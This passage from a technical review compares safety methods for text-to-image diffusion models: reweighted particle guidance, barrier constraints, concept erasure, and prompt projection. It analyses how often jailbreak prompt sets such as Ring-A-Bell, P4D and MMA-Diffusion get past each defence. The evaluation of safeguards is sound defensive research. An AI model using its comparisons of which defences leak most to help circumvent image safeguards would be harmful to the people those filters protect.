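At each step, an existing negative-guidance rule moves every sample. This rule is called the proposal, and it can be the Safe Denoiser, Safe Latent Diffusion or Dynamic Negative Guidance. Each sample also carries a weight w, which the method updates by

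w_{t−1} = w_t · r_t · (1 − f_{t−1}(x_{t−1}))^{λ_{t−1}} / (1 − f_t(x_t))^{λ_t}

The strength λ_t rises from 0 in pure noise to λ at the end. The factor r_t is the probability density of the move under the unguided model, divided by its density under the proposal. It lowers the weight of moves that guidance made too common.

In a one-pixel example, the unguided model draws the next value from a normal distribution with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.1, while the proposal shifts the mean to 0.42. A draw at 0.40 gives r_t = exp(−(0.01 − 0.0004)/0.02) = 0.62. If f falls from 0.30 to 0.20 during the step and λ_t rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the last factor is 1.05. The sample looks safer than before, but its weight falls to 65% of its previous value because the change is mostly due to the proposal pushing it.

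The same ratios also make it possible to compute the classifier's loss from the group. The loss requires ordinary samples, but the samples in the group have been steered. Multiplying only the factors r_t gives each sample a second weight, and these weights make the group represent the unguided model again. If the user supplies a negative prompt instead of files, a third set of weights makes the same group represent the unwanted class.

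Eventually a few samples carry most of the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Four samples with weights 5, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective size of only 2.3. When the effective size falls below a threshold, the method resamples by drawing a new group from the old one in proportion to the weights, so high-weight samples are copied and low-weight ones tend to disappear. It then resets all weights to 1, and fresh noise in later steps makes the copies diverge.

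Uneven weights are the main practical weakness of particle methods. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) notes that the weights in the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, an earlier particle method, can be extremely uneven at the final resampling step.

### The theorem and its proof

Takagi and Sugiyama prove that the weighted group converges to the target. For any bounded quantity that can be measured on an image, such as whether a detector flags it, the weighted average over the group approaches the average under p_target with probability 1 as the number of samples and references grows.

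The proof has three parts. With enough data, the classifier that minimises the loss approaches the true posterior. The weighted group then follows whatever target the classifier defines, by a law of large numbers for particle methods. Finally, the classifier factors cancel along each path. Each one appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, so their product is

(1 − f_0(x_0))^λ

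In the limit of many samples, only the classifier at the clean end affects the result. Bad estimates at earlier noise levels can make the weights uneven and waste samples, but they cause no bias in that limit. Dynamic Negative Guidance lacks this protection because an early error in its posterior changes every later push.

### Where the theorem applies

The target uses the distribution that the pretrained sampler actually produces, with its finite number of steps and its imperfect network, so the proof, unlike the safe denoiser theorem, doesn't assume exact scores. But the group also inherits the model's defects, so if the model draws malformed hands, even a perfect implementation of PU Steering will draw them too.

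The theorem also requires p(c | x) to stay between δ and 1 − δ for some positive δ. This keeps the weights bounded, but it excludes the sharp partition of the safe denoiser theorem, in which every posterior for a clean image is 0 or 1. It also means the target always contains some unwanted images. Suppose p(c | x) is 0.99 for clearly unsafe images and 0.01 for clearly safe ones, and an attack prompt gives 96.2% unsafe images, as on MMA-Diffusion. The target would still be 20% unsafe at λ = 1 and 0.26% unsafe at λ = 2.

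The proofs assume that the references are a random sample of the unwanted images that the model itself would produce, and that the classifier is flexible enough to represent the true posterior.

The proof also covers a slightly different algorithm from the one used in practice. In practice, one group of samples both trains the classifier and produces the output, so the classifier's errors depend on the samples it weights. In the proof, the classifier is trained on a separate group, and the proposal includes the unguided model's move with a fixed probability to keep r_t bounded. Even for this version, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a user can't use it to determine whether 128 samples are enough.

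### A mixture of twelve clusters

Takagi and Sugiyama first tested the method on a three-dimensional mixture of 12 bell curves, three to avoid and nine to keep, for which the scores and the true posterior are known exactly. They drew 1,024 samples in 100 steps and averaged the results over 50 random layouts.

In the table, the leak is the average probability that a sample belongs to the unwanted class. The Wasserstein distance is roughly the root-mean-square distance the samples would have to move to match the true safe distribution. The oracle is a sampler that uses the exact safe score.

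| Method | Leak | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.012 | 1.5 |
| No guidance | 0.253 | 3.6 |
| Fixed weight 0.5 | 0.068 | 9.7 |
| Fixed weight 1 | 0.018 | 20.5 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, strength 1 | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, strength 2 | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| PU Steering | 0.012 | 1.8 |

The fixed weight avoids the unwanted clusters by pushing samples far from all the data. Dynamic Negative Guidance does much better. At its theoretically correct strength, its samples are slightly closer to the safe distribution than PU Steering's, but it leaks four times as much. PU Steering is the only practical method in the table that does well on both measures.

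Takagi and Sugiyama's own results qualify their claim that extra computation can't systematically reduce the bias of existing methods. When they raised the number of steps from 100 to 2,000, the leak of Dynamic Negative Guidance at strength 1 fell from 0.053 to 0.020, while the oracle's stayed at about 0.011. This improvement depended on exact scores, which image models don't have.

But adding samples didn't visibly bring PU Steering closer to the oracle. With 64 samples, the Wasserstein distance was 3.5 for PU Steering and 3.6 for the oracle, and with 1,024 samples it was 1.9 and 1.5. Both methods' distances fell because a larger group covers the distribution better, and the differences between the methods are within the variation across layouts. Takagi and Sugiyama attribute the remaining gap to resampling, which left some of the nine clusters with too many samples and others with too few.

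The experiment also departs from the theorem by using the wrong share of unwanted samples in the classifier's loss. The true share was 25%, but the share used in the loss fell from 15% at the start of sampling to about 2% at the end, so the true posterior no longer minimises the loss. The classifier separated unwanted from wanted samples almost perfectly, but its gradient pointed in quite a different direction from the true one (cosine similarity of about 0.17).

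### Avoiding a class of small photographs

The next test used CIFAR-10, with groups of 128 samples, 250 steps and 200 references for each unwanted class. The Safe Denoiser was both the comparison and the proposal. PU Steering used η = 0.3 and λ = 1.5. Each cell gives the share of 10,240 images that a separate classifier assigned to the unwanted class, followed by the FID against real photographs of the other classes.

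| Unwanted class | Safe Denoiser, η = 0.3 | Safe Denoiser, η = 0.5 | PU Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 4.78%, FID 20.75 | 2.95%, FID 45.96 | 3.50%, FID 24.65 |
| Cat | 7.16%, FID 20.63 | 6.10%, FID 44.53 | 5.66%, FID 24.95 |
| Frog | 2.55%, FID 41.53 | 0.87%, FID 93.59 | 1.96%, FID 49.25 |
| Ship | 3.63%, FID 23.68 | 1.76%, FID 55.77 | 2.52%, FID 27.44 |

Adding the classifier and resampling to the weaker Safe Denoiser removed about a fifth to a third of the remaining unwanted images and raised the FID by 4 to 8 points. Strengthening the Safe Denoiser instead usually removed more of them but raised the FID by 24 to 52 points. Part of that increase may come from leaving the Safe Denoiser's correction on for 92% of the steps, since Safety-Guided Flow, a closely related method, gave better images when it stopped early.

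The theorem does not cover these runs, as Takagi and Sugiyama acknowledge. With so few samples, they replaced the positive-unlabelled loss with an ordinary loss that treats the current samples as safe examples. They also set r_t to 1 in the main weights, because in 3,072 dimensions the ratio varies too much for 128 samples.

Setting r_t to 1 removes the part of the method that corrects the proposal's bias. For a given classifier, samples in a very large group would then follow the Safe Denoiser's output distribution multiplied by (1 − f)^λ, instead of the model's distribution multiplied by that factor. If the Safe Denoiser has pushed away too many harmless images near the references, resampling won't restore their proper share. The results therefore show the benefit of adding a learned selection step to guidance, but not of correcting guidance towards the exact target.

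Avoiding four vehicle classes at once was harder. With the Safe Denoiser alone, 27.6% of samples were vehicles, compared with 40% of the training data. PU Steering reduced this to 19.9% at λ = 1 and 20.9% at λ = 2. The standard deviation between groups rose from 6 percentage points at λ = 1 to 18 at λ = 2, so some groups contained very few vehicles and others many. On average, only 56 of the 128 final samples had different ancestors, and the lowest effective sample size during a run averaged 10.

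### Avoiding Van Gogh

The largest test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a single prompt, for a painting of a café terrace at night under a starry sky. The prompt doesn't name Van Gogh, but the images often look like his work. The proposal was Safe Latent Diffusion, at a strength above its published maximum.

A separate detector gave each image a probability of being in Van Gogh's style, and the table shows the average. To approximate the ideal result, Takagi and Sugiyama generated 8,192 ordinary images and kept the 2,048 with the lowest probabilities. They measured FID against this filtered set, and the last row shows the results for a second set filtered the same way.

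| Method | Average style probability | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 0.409 | 60.98 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, published maximum | 0.334 | 43.08 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, as used for the proposal | 0.317 | 41.82 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, lowest FID | 0.303 | 44.88 |
| Fixed weight, lowest FID | 0.224 | 82.75 |
| PU Steering, 64 samples | 0.276 | 33.46 |
| PU Steering, 128 samples | 0.235 | 28.10 |
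| Filtered ordinary images | 0.238 | 18.52 |

With 128 samples, PU Steering matched the filtered images on style and had the best FID of the guidance methods. The fixed weight reached a slightly lower style probability, but it did so by washing out the colours and distorting the scene. Doubling the group from 64 to 128 samples helped by more than the variation between runs, since repeating the 64-sample run changed the style probability by only 0.004. Most of the benefit came from resampling. Without it, 64 samples at λ = 8 had a style probability of 0.314, almost the same as the proposal alone.

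However, raising λ from 16 to 24 with 128 samples increased the style probability from 0.235 to 0.253, although in theory a higher λ should make the target contain less of the unwanted style. These runs again set r_t to 1 and also limited how far apart the weights could drift. They rescaled the classifier's scores relative to the rest of the group, so f no longer estimated the true posterior, and some images would have received high scores even in a group without any imitations.

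The test covers one prompt and one painter, so it leaves open how well PU Steering handles adversarial prompts or preserves other painters' styles.

### The cost of running samples together

The classifier and the weights add little computation. In the Van Gogh test, they reused predictions that Safe Latent Diffusion already makes. Most of the added computation comes from generating the group. Someone who wants 128 different pictures for the same prompt can use most of the output, but someone who wants one picture must still generate all 128, which takes almost seven minutes at the 3.18 seconds per image that Kim and colleagues measured for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. A service couldn't easily fill the group with other users' requests, because the weights compare samples from the same prompt.

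Rejection sampling can take less computation than resampling a group when only a few images are needed, since it averages about 26 attempts per safe image even when 96.2% of outputs are unsafe. For a large set of images, rejection takes more computation. The Van Gogh filter discarded three quarters of its images, whereas PU Steering returned its whole group and used about one and a half times as much network computation per image as ordinary prompting. However, images in a resampled group may share ancestors, whereas rejection sampling gives independent images.

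Resampling also can't create safe images that no sample was heading towards. Without guidance, a group of 64 samples for such a prompt would contain between two and three safe ones on average, and none about 8% of the time. A good proposal makes safe samples more common, so the choice of guidance rule still matters even though the theorem holds for any rule.

Fast models are another difficulty. Copies diverge only if later steps add fresh noise, so a deterministic sampler would turn them into identical pictures. Even a random sampler can do little to separate them in four steps.

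### A threshold instead of a gradual penalty

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo*, use a particle method with a different target. They start from a desired density p_A and an undesired density p_B and keep p_A only where

p_A(x) > γ p_B(x)

for a chosen γ above 1. If p_A is the model's ordinary distribution, this keeps an image only when p(c | x) is below π/γ. With π = 0.1 and γ = 2, for example, everything with at least a 5% chance of being unwanted disappears. PU Steering at λ = 1 would keep 95% of the weight of an image at that threshold. In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the hard threshold with a smooth one.

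At each step, their sampler also tries several strengths for part of the push and picks the one that keeps the weights most even. However, it calculates the weights from a Gaussian approximation, so it doesn't have PU Steering's convergence guarantee.

On a two-dimensional mixture of 40 clusters, Wang and colleagues' samples looked closest to the target. Dynamic Negative Guidance displaced some of the wanted clusters, and the Safe Denoiser weakened or lost wanted clusters near unwanted ones. Wang and colleagues say the Safe Denoiser does this because it uses only the unwanted density and omits the denominator of the unsafe odds.

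### Keeping every sample inside a set

For a robot arm or a physical simulation, a correct distribution may be less important than never breaking a rule. Gadginmath and colleagues express the rule as a control barrier function h, which is negative only for unsafe samples, as in the analysis of Safety-Guided Flow. Pure noise almost never satisfies the rule, so they add an allowance ε(t):

h̃(x, t) = h(x) + ε(t)

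The allowance starts large enough to make h̃ positive for the initial noise and shrinks to zero by the end of sampling. The allowed region is therefore wide at first and gradually tightens around the safe set. After each step, the new value must satisfy

h̃_next ≥ (1 − αΔt) h̃_current

where Δt is the step size and α is a constant with αΔt at most 1. With αΔt = 0.1, a value of 0.20 may fall to 0.18 but no lower. Since h̃ starts positive and each step keeps at least a non-negative fraction of it, it never becomes negative. At the end the allowance is zero, so h itself can't be negative either. The sampler draws the random noise for a step before choosing the push, so the guarantee holds for every sequence of noise and not just on average.

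The algorithm finds the smallest push that satisfies a linear approximation of this condition. The approximation has an error at every step, and Gadginmath and colleagues do not bound the total error, so the proof covers the exact condition but not quite the program they ran. They still saw no violations in their main experiments. In one, a model of bedroom pictures had to reproduce a given 50-by-70-pixel window at a fixed position, and the model drew a plausible room around it. In another, a robot's planned movements broke a smoothness rule 14 times per episode without the method and never with it. The task score stayed at 0.92, and planning time rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

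Gadginmath and colleagues also bound the KL divergence between the corrected and original distributions. The bound is half the expected sum of ‖u‖²Δt/g², where u is the push, Δt the time step and g the size of the noise, so a push of a given size adds less to the bound early in sampling, when the noise is larger. But the proof treats each corrected step as a Gaussian with a shifted mean, which is valid only if the sampler chooses the push before it draws the noise.

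The stated bound fails in a one-step example. Suppose the original step draws x from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rule is x ≥ 0. The smallest push moves every negative draw to exactly 0, so half of all samples end up there. The original model has zero probability of producing exactly 0, so the divergence is infinite, although the stated bound is 0.25. Conditioning on the rule would instead keep the positive half of the bell curve and double its density, so enforcing a constraint with the smallest push is not the same as sampling the safe distribution.

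A strong safety push can also produce results unlike anything in the training data. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2026) proves that this happens in robot planning when the outward part of the push exceeds the model's pull back towards the data by a sufficient margin. In one of its maze examples, an earlier barrier-based planner produced a path that the robot could not follow. The paper's alternative chooses safe waypoints first, then uses the diffusion model to fill in the path between them. It reached the goal without a collision in 98% of episodes, compared with 40–50% for the baselines.

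### Why "unsafe image" is hard to write as a formula

A barrier function works well when the rule is already a calculation, such as a limit on acceleration or the required colour of certain pixels. A rule against copying a known photograph can also be written this way, with h as the distance to the file minus a radius, which is essentially the rule behind sparse repellency. But whether a picture is sexual or violent depends on what it depicts, and no simple function of the pixel values captures that.

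A trained classifier is the obvious substitute. Gadginmath and colleagues tried classifiers and CLIP scores, which failed on several occasions. The classifier sometimes rated an unsafe image as safe with high confidence, so the condition already held and the sampler made no correction. The theorem still holds in such a case because the image satisfies h ≥ 0, but the formula doesn't describe what the user meant. PU Steering also relies on a learned classifier, but its theorem includes the classifier's error and requires that error to approach zero as the amount of data grows.

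Models that work on compressed images add another difficulty. When Gadginmath and colleagues tried to place the window in a picture from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the patch came out blurred and in the wrong colours. They attribute this to the decoder, which turns the latent into pixels and can't be inverted exactly. That can't be the whole explanation, because they calculated h on the decoded image, so any latent that satisfied the condition would decode to an acceptable picture. Either the linear approximation was too inaccurate when applied through the decoder, or no latent near the sampler's path could reproduce the window closely enough.

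## Results on image models, and comparison with fine-tuning and unlearning

The main alternative to negative guidance is to change the model's weights so that it stops producing a concept. The two approaches are closely related, since Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), one of the most widely used weight-changing methods, trains the network to make the negatively guided prediction by itself.

### Storing the guidance in the weights

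Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, keep a frozen copy of the original model, with noise prediction ε*, and train a second copy, ε_θ, to minimise the average of

‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − [ε*(x_t) − η (ε*(x_t, c) − ε*(x_t))]‖²

where c is a text that names the unwanted concept. The expression in square brackets is the fixed-weight rule for a negative prompt. Training needs only this text, because the model generates its own training images.

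After training, the sampler still applies classifier-free guidance. If the prediction without a prompt has not changed, a prompt that names the concept gives

ε*(x_t) − λη (ε*(x_t, c) − ε*(x_t))

With η = 1 and λ = 7.5, training builds into the model a push away from the concept with a weight of 7.5. The loss sets no target for prompts that produce the same content with different wording, so protection against them depends on how well the change generalizes.

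That in turn depends on which weights the training changes. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes two variants of ESD. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, and is meant for concepts tied to particular words, such as an artist's name. ESD-u changes the other layers and is meant for concepts such as nudity that can appear without being named. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) mainly uses ESD-x because ESD-u's broader changes can significantly degrade other concepts.

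Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, propose that erasure might either interfere with the guidance that leads to a concept or make the model less likely to produce the concept at all. The ESD loss directly trains only the first. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) suggests that the negatively guided target itself limits how much nudity ESD can remove, since sampling methods based on negative guidance had similar trouble.

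ESD also needs adapting for newer models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found the original procedure incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a later version that applies the loss to velocities. In fast distilled models, the vector that ESD relies on is distorted in both size and angle. Ziv and Sharif found it 1.2 to 3.9 times as large in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo as in its teacher, and 2 to 5 times as large in FLUX Schnell as in FLUX.1-dev.

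### Editing the attention layers with a formula

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) avoids training. In a cross-attention layer, a matrix W turns the embedding of each word into numbers that the image layers use. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that UCE replaces W with a matrix that sends the unwanted concepts to chosen harmless outputs and leaves the outputs for other concepts as they were. In its simplest form, it minimises

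Σ_i ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ_j ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

where the c_i are the unwanted concepts, the v_i their new outputs and the c_j the concepts to preserve. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution.

The second sum protects only the concepts on the list. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and W_old leaves embeddings unchanged. The user wants to send (1, 0) to zero and preserve (0.6, 0.8). One matrix does both, but it also turns (0, 1) into (0.75, 1). The output for (0, 1) changes because it isn't on the list, even though it is orthogonal to the erased embedding.

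RECE extends UCE. After each edit, it derives an embedding that still produces the concept, then edits the matrix again to remove that embedding too. MACE aims to erase many concepts at once. It combines a closed-form edit with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the whole network.

### Training with a reward

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates images during training and learns from scores for them. The score comes from a CLIP-style network that embeds images and texts in the same space. A direction v in that space runs from the average of some unsafe descriptions to the average of some safe ones. If a prompt's embedding z points away from v, the reward is the similarity between the image and a shifted prompt,

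z′ = (z + αv) / ‖z + αv‖, with α = 0.5

For a prompt with a cosine similarity of −0.2 to v, the shifted version has a similarity of 0.29 to v and still 0.88 to the original prompt. The reward is therefore highest for a safe image that is close to the request. Training compares several images for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

A reward that only punished similarity to unsafe prompts damaged image quality much more than the shifted reward, which also used harmless prompts in training. The first reduced the average unsafe score from 0.99 to 0.018 but raised the FID from 90.91 to 167.49. The shifted reward reduced the score to 0.002, with an FID of 98.52.

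On the 4,703 user prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected, NudeNet detected 646 body parts in the unmodified model's images. It detected 312 for ESD-x, 182 for UCE, 121 for ESD-u, 109 for MACE, 66 for RECE and 31 for SafeDiffusion-R1. A SafeDiffusion-R1 variant trained without safe descriptions had only 15, but these counts include feet, bellies and armpits, which account for 12 of the 15. This variant did poorly on other kinds of harm. Q16 marked 33.43% of its images as inappropriate, compared with 18.07% for the standard version and 48.9% for the unmodified model. The paper's abstract reports the 15 detections and the 18.07% together, although they come from different models.

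### SAFREE: changing the prompt before sampling

SAFREE changes neither the weights nor the denoiser. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, start with the embeddings of unsafe phrases such as "Pornography", and let P be the projection onto the subspace that these embeddings span. For each token in the user's prompt, the method averages the embeddings of all the other tokens and computes

d_i = ‖(I − P) p̄_i‖

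where p̄_i is the average without token i. This is the distance between the rest of the prompt and the unsafe subspace. If d_i is more than 1% above the average of the other distances, leaving out the token makes the prompt look safer, so SAFREE flags it.

Suppose the unsafe subspace is the horizontal axis and the prompt has three tokens, at (0, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0.2). The average of the remaining tokens is at distance 1 from the axis without the third token, and at distance 0.6 without either of the others, so SAFREE flags the third. It then removes that token's unsafe part, which leaves (0, 0.2), and keeps the result within the space spanned by these averages.

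The sampler uses the altered prompt for 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p′)) steps, where p is the original prompt embedding and p′ the projected one. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, this is always between five and nine steps. SAFREE also weakens coarse image features that the altered prompt has amplified.

### Nudity attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Kim and colleagues compared these approaches on three sets of attack prompts. The table gives attack success rates and the FID against real photographs.

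| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 |
| ESD | 45.6% | 42.2% | 62.8% | 27.38 |
| RECE | 17.7% | 28.4% | 65.1% | 33.94 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion + Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.59 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.55 |

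Adding the Safe Denoiser helped on every set. On the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, its combination with SAFREE let through 10 images and RECE let through 14, too small a difference to rank them. The 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts give firmer evidence. On these, the Safe Denoiser alone let through 63.3% of attacks, SAFREE alone 60.1%, and the two combined 46.9%. If the two defences failed independently, about 38% of attacks would get past both, so they tend to miss the same prompts, but each catches some that the other misses.

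Choi and colleagues tested more methods. Their attack prompts included P4D, a collection built by comparing a restricted model's predictions with an unrestricted one's. The Ring-A-Bell column gives the range over three versions of the Ring-A-Bell prompt set. The FID compares images with those of the unmodified model.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
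| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 89.5–92.6% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | – |
| ESD | 2.1–5.3% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 53.39 |
| UCE | 11.6–15.8% | 29.8% | 12.0% | 36.4% | 63.30 |
| RECE | 4.2–9.5% | 37.7% | 15.5% | 69.5% | 58.40 |
| MACE | 13.7–17.9% | 15.9% | 15.5% | 12.7% | 67.49 |
| SAFREE | 36.8–52.6% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 61.1% | 55.79 |
| Fixed negative prompt | 16.8–21.1% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.74 |
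| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 20.0–22.1% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 55.97 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 1.1–2.1% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.05 |

Concept Removal Guidance had the lowest attack success rate on five of the six sets, while MACE and Dynamic Negative Guidance did better on MMA-Diffusion. Choi and colleagues report that their method cut attack success on the Ring-A-Bell sets by 48% to 60% compared with the best earlier defence. However, the rates are consistent with sets of 95 prompts, in which case the reductions would be from two images to one, from five to two and from four to two. The advantage on P4D is much more convincing, with a rate of 2.6% compared with 15.2% for ESD.

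The ranking of methods on MMA-Diffusion also depends on the chosen guidance strength. Raising Concept Removal Guidance's multiplier from 1.8 to 2.2 lowered its rate there from 16.4% to 8.3%, and its FID rose only to 40.43. Dynamic Negative Guidance reached 7.9% at a higher temperature, with an FID of 57.25. Choi and colleagues studied these settings on the same attack sets they used for the comparison, so some of the advantage may come from tuning. Their choice of negative words explains less of it, because giving SAFREE the same words lowered its rate on P4D only from 52.9% to 42.3%.

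Dynamic Negative Guidance and Concept Removal Guidance let through far fewer MMA-Diffusion attacks than SAFREE, although all three describe nudity in words. Kim and colleagues attribute the weakness of text-based defences on these attacks to the lack of explicit words in the prompts, and the Safe Denoiser's gains to its use of images. A more likely explanation for SAFREE's weakness is that it checks the prompt before there is an image, while the other two methods respond to the image as it forms.

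### Why ESD scores 24% in one paper and 87% in another

The two papers disagree sharply about ESD, and Yoon and colleagues report a third figure. These are the attack success rates on MMA-Diffusion in all three:

| Method | Kim and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.2% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| SAFREE | 60.1% | 61.1% | 58.5% |
| RECE | 65.1% | 69.5% | 67.5% |
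| ESD | 62.8% | 24.2% | 87.3% |
| UCE | – | 36.4% | 86.7% |
| MACE | – | 12.7% | 18.3% |

The papers report nearly the same values in the first three rows, so differences in the prompts or the detector can't explain the 63-point gap for ESD. The papers must have tested different erased models under the same name. The results for UCE vary almost as much.

A claim that guidance beats ESD means little unless the paper specifies the ESD model, because these models differ in variant, strength (η) and length of training. Kim and colleagues don't say which variant they used, and Choi and colleagues label theirs only "ESD". The ESD model in Yoon and colleagues' cost comparison had 94.65% of its weights changed, which suggests ESD-u. For nudity, *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* tried ESD-x at η = 3 and ESD-u at η = 1 and 3, with 1,000 training steps. *Continual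 Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) used ESD-x with 200 steps.

MACE is more consistent. The two tables that include it omit SAFREE with the Safe Denoiser, but SAFREE's own rate is stable enough across tables to allow a rough comparison. On MMA-Diffusion, SAFREE with the Safe Denoiser has a rate of 46.9%, which is far above MACE's 12.7% and 18.3% and about the same as the 45.3% for a fixed negative prompt in Choi and colleagues' test.

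Sampling settings also affect the results. When Choi and colleagues switched to a deterministic sampler, the rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 45.3% to 59.8% for the fixed negative prompt and fell from 16.4% to 9.9% for Concept Removal Guidance.

The FID figures are even harder to compare, because only Kim and colleagues measure FID against photographs. A safeguard can then score better than the unmodified model, as SAFREE with the Safe Denoiser does. Choi and colleagues compare each safeguard's images with the unmodified model's on 1,000 captions, as do Yoon and colleagues, but their results differ. UCE changes the images less than SAFREE in Yoon and colleagues' table (31.25 against 36.35) and more in Choi and colleagues' (63.30 against 55.79).

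### Seven kinds of harmful content

Nudity is a fairly uniform target, so Kim and colleagues also tested a broader one. They drew 10,000 prompts from CoPro, a collection that covers seven categories of harm, and used 3,000 mixed reference images. The table shows the average probability of inappropriate content according to Q16, without and with the Safe Denoiser.

| Category | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Safe Latent Diffusion | SAFREE |
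|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.269 → 0.206 | 0.223 → 0.168 | 0.182 → 0.156 |
| Hate | 0.154 → 0.148 | 0.106 → 0.113 | 0.118 → 0.112 |
| Illegal activity | 0.206 → 0.197 | 0.161 → 0.152 | 0.144 → 0.161 |
| Self-harm | 0.319 → 0.209 | 0.247 → 0.169 | 0.183 → 0.153 |
| Sexual | 0.120 → 0.109 | 0.078 → 0.078 | 0.085 → 0.083 |
| Shocking | 0.221 → 0.209 | 0.158 → 0.165 | 0.150 → 0.159 |
| Violence | 0.274 → 0.230 | 0.217 → 0.212 | 0.206 → 0.185 |
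| Average | 0.223 → 0.187 | 0.170 → 0.151 | 0.153 → 0.144 |

The average improved in all three cases, mostly because of gains on self-harm, harassment and violence. Illegal activity and shocking content got slightly worse when the Safe Denoiser was added to SAFREE. For illegal activity, this is possibly because it has no typical appearance, so a picture of a drug deal may look no more like any reference image than a picture of two people talking does. Kim and colleagues left weight-changing methods out of this test because no official checkpoints existed for it.

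Prompt-based guidance also has to cover each kind of harm separately. With a negative prompt about nudity, Concept Removal Guidance let through 87% to 91% of Ring-A-Bell's violence attacks. With a negative prompt about blood and weapons, it let through 25% to 30%, compared with 35% to 40% for Dynamic Negative Guidance and 63% to 76% for a fixed negative prompt.

### SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3

Choi and colleagues repeated the nudity test on two larger models. Each cell gives attack success on P4D, UnlearnDiff and MMA-Diffusion, in that order.

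| Method | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 74.8%, 49.3%, 44.0% | 67.5%, 54.2%, 48.6% |
| SAFREE | 43.7%, 23.2%, 17.9% | 24.5%, 31.7%, 13.1% |
| Fixed negative prompt | 20.5%, 14.1%, 6.4% | 13.9%, 20.4%, 9.0% |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 14.6%, 9.9%, 2.9% | 13.2%, 18.3%, 2.4% |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 6.0%, 7.7%, 1.6% | 6.0%, 8.5%, 2.4% |

The methods rank in much the same order as before, but MMA-Diffusion is now the easiest set for every defence. Its prompts succeed about half as often against the unmodified newer models as against Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they may not transfer well. The low rates therefore don't show that the newer models would resist attacks designed for them.

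Kim and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3 on 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts. The unmodified model produced 24 unsafe images (30.4%). SAFREE reduced this to 22 (27.8%), and adding the Safe Denoiser to SAFREE reduced it to 16 (20.3%). Yoon and colleagues reported higher rates, 64.6% for the unmodified model and 43.0% with SAFREE. Kim and colleagues say they used the same prompts as earlier papers, so the difference probably comes from how each team ran the model.

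### The cost of each image and each new request

Changing a model's weights takes time only once, whereas most guidance adds time to every image. Yoon and colleagues measured both times on a single graphics card, with 100 sampling steps.

| Method | Preparation | Time per image | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | about 4,500 s | 6.78 s | 94.65% |
| UCE | about 1 s | 6.78 s | 2.23% |
| RECE | about 3 s | 6.80 s | 2.23% |
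| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | none | 9.82 s | 0% |
| SAFREE | none | 9.85 s | 0% |

SAFREE takes about three seconds longer per image than ESD, so ESD makes up its training time after roughly 1,500 images. The Safe Denoiser alone adds only about 0.02 seconds per image, so ESD would need more than 200,000 images to make up its training time against it. UCE saves time from the first image. SafeDiffusion-R1 needs about 72 GPU-hours of training.

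Guidance has more of an advantage over erasure when requests keep arriving, because an operator can add a file or a phrase immediately and withdraw it just as easily. Erasure requires another edit to the model for each request, and these edits can interfere with one another. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* addresses this problem, and one of the methods it tests takes 2,000 training iterations per request.

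Guidance has a similar problem. When Choi and colleagues suppressed nudity and violence together with separate negative prompts, the time per image rose from 4.80 to 6.42 seconds, the FID from 36.05 to 43.15, and the success rate of MMA-Diffusion's nudity attacks from 16.4% to 20.5%. If each further concept added as much time as the second, ten concepts would take about 19 seconds per image, compared with 3.20 for the unmodified model. Adding reference files increases the time per image by much less.

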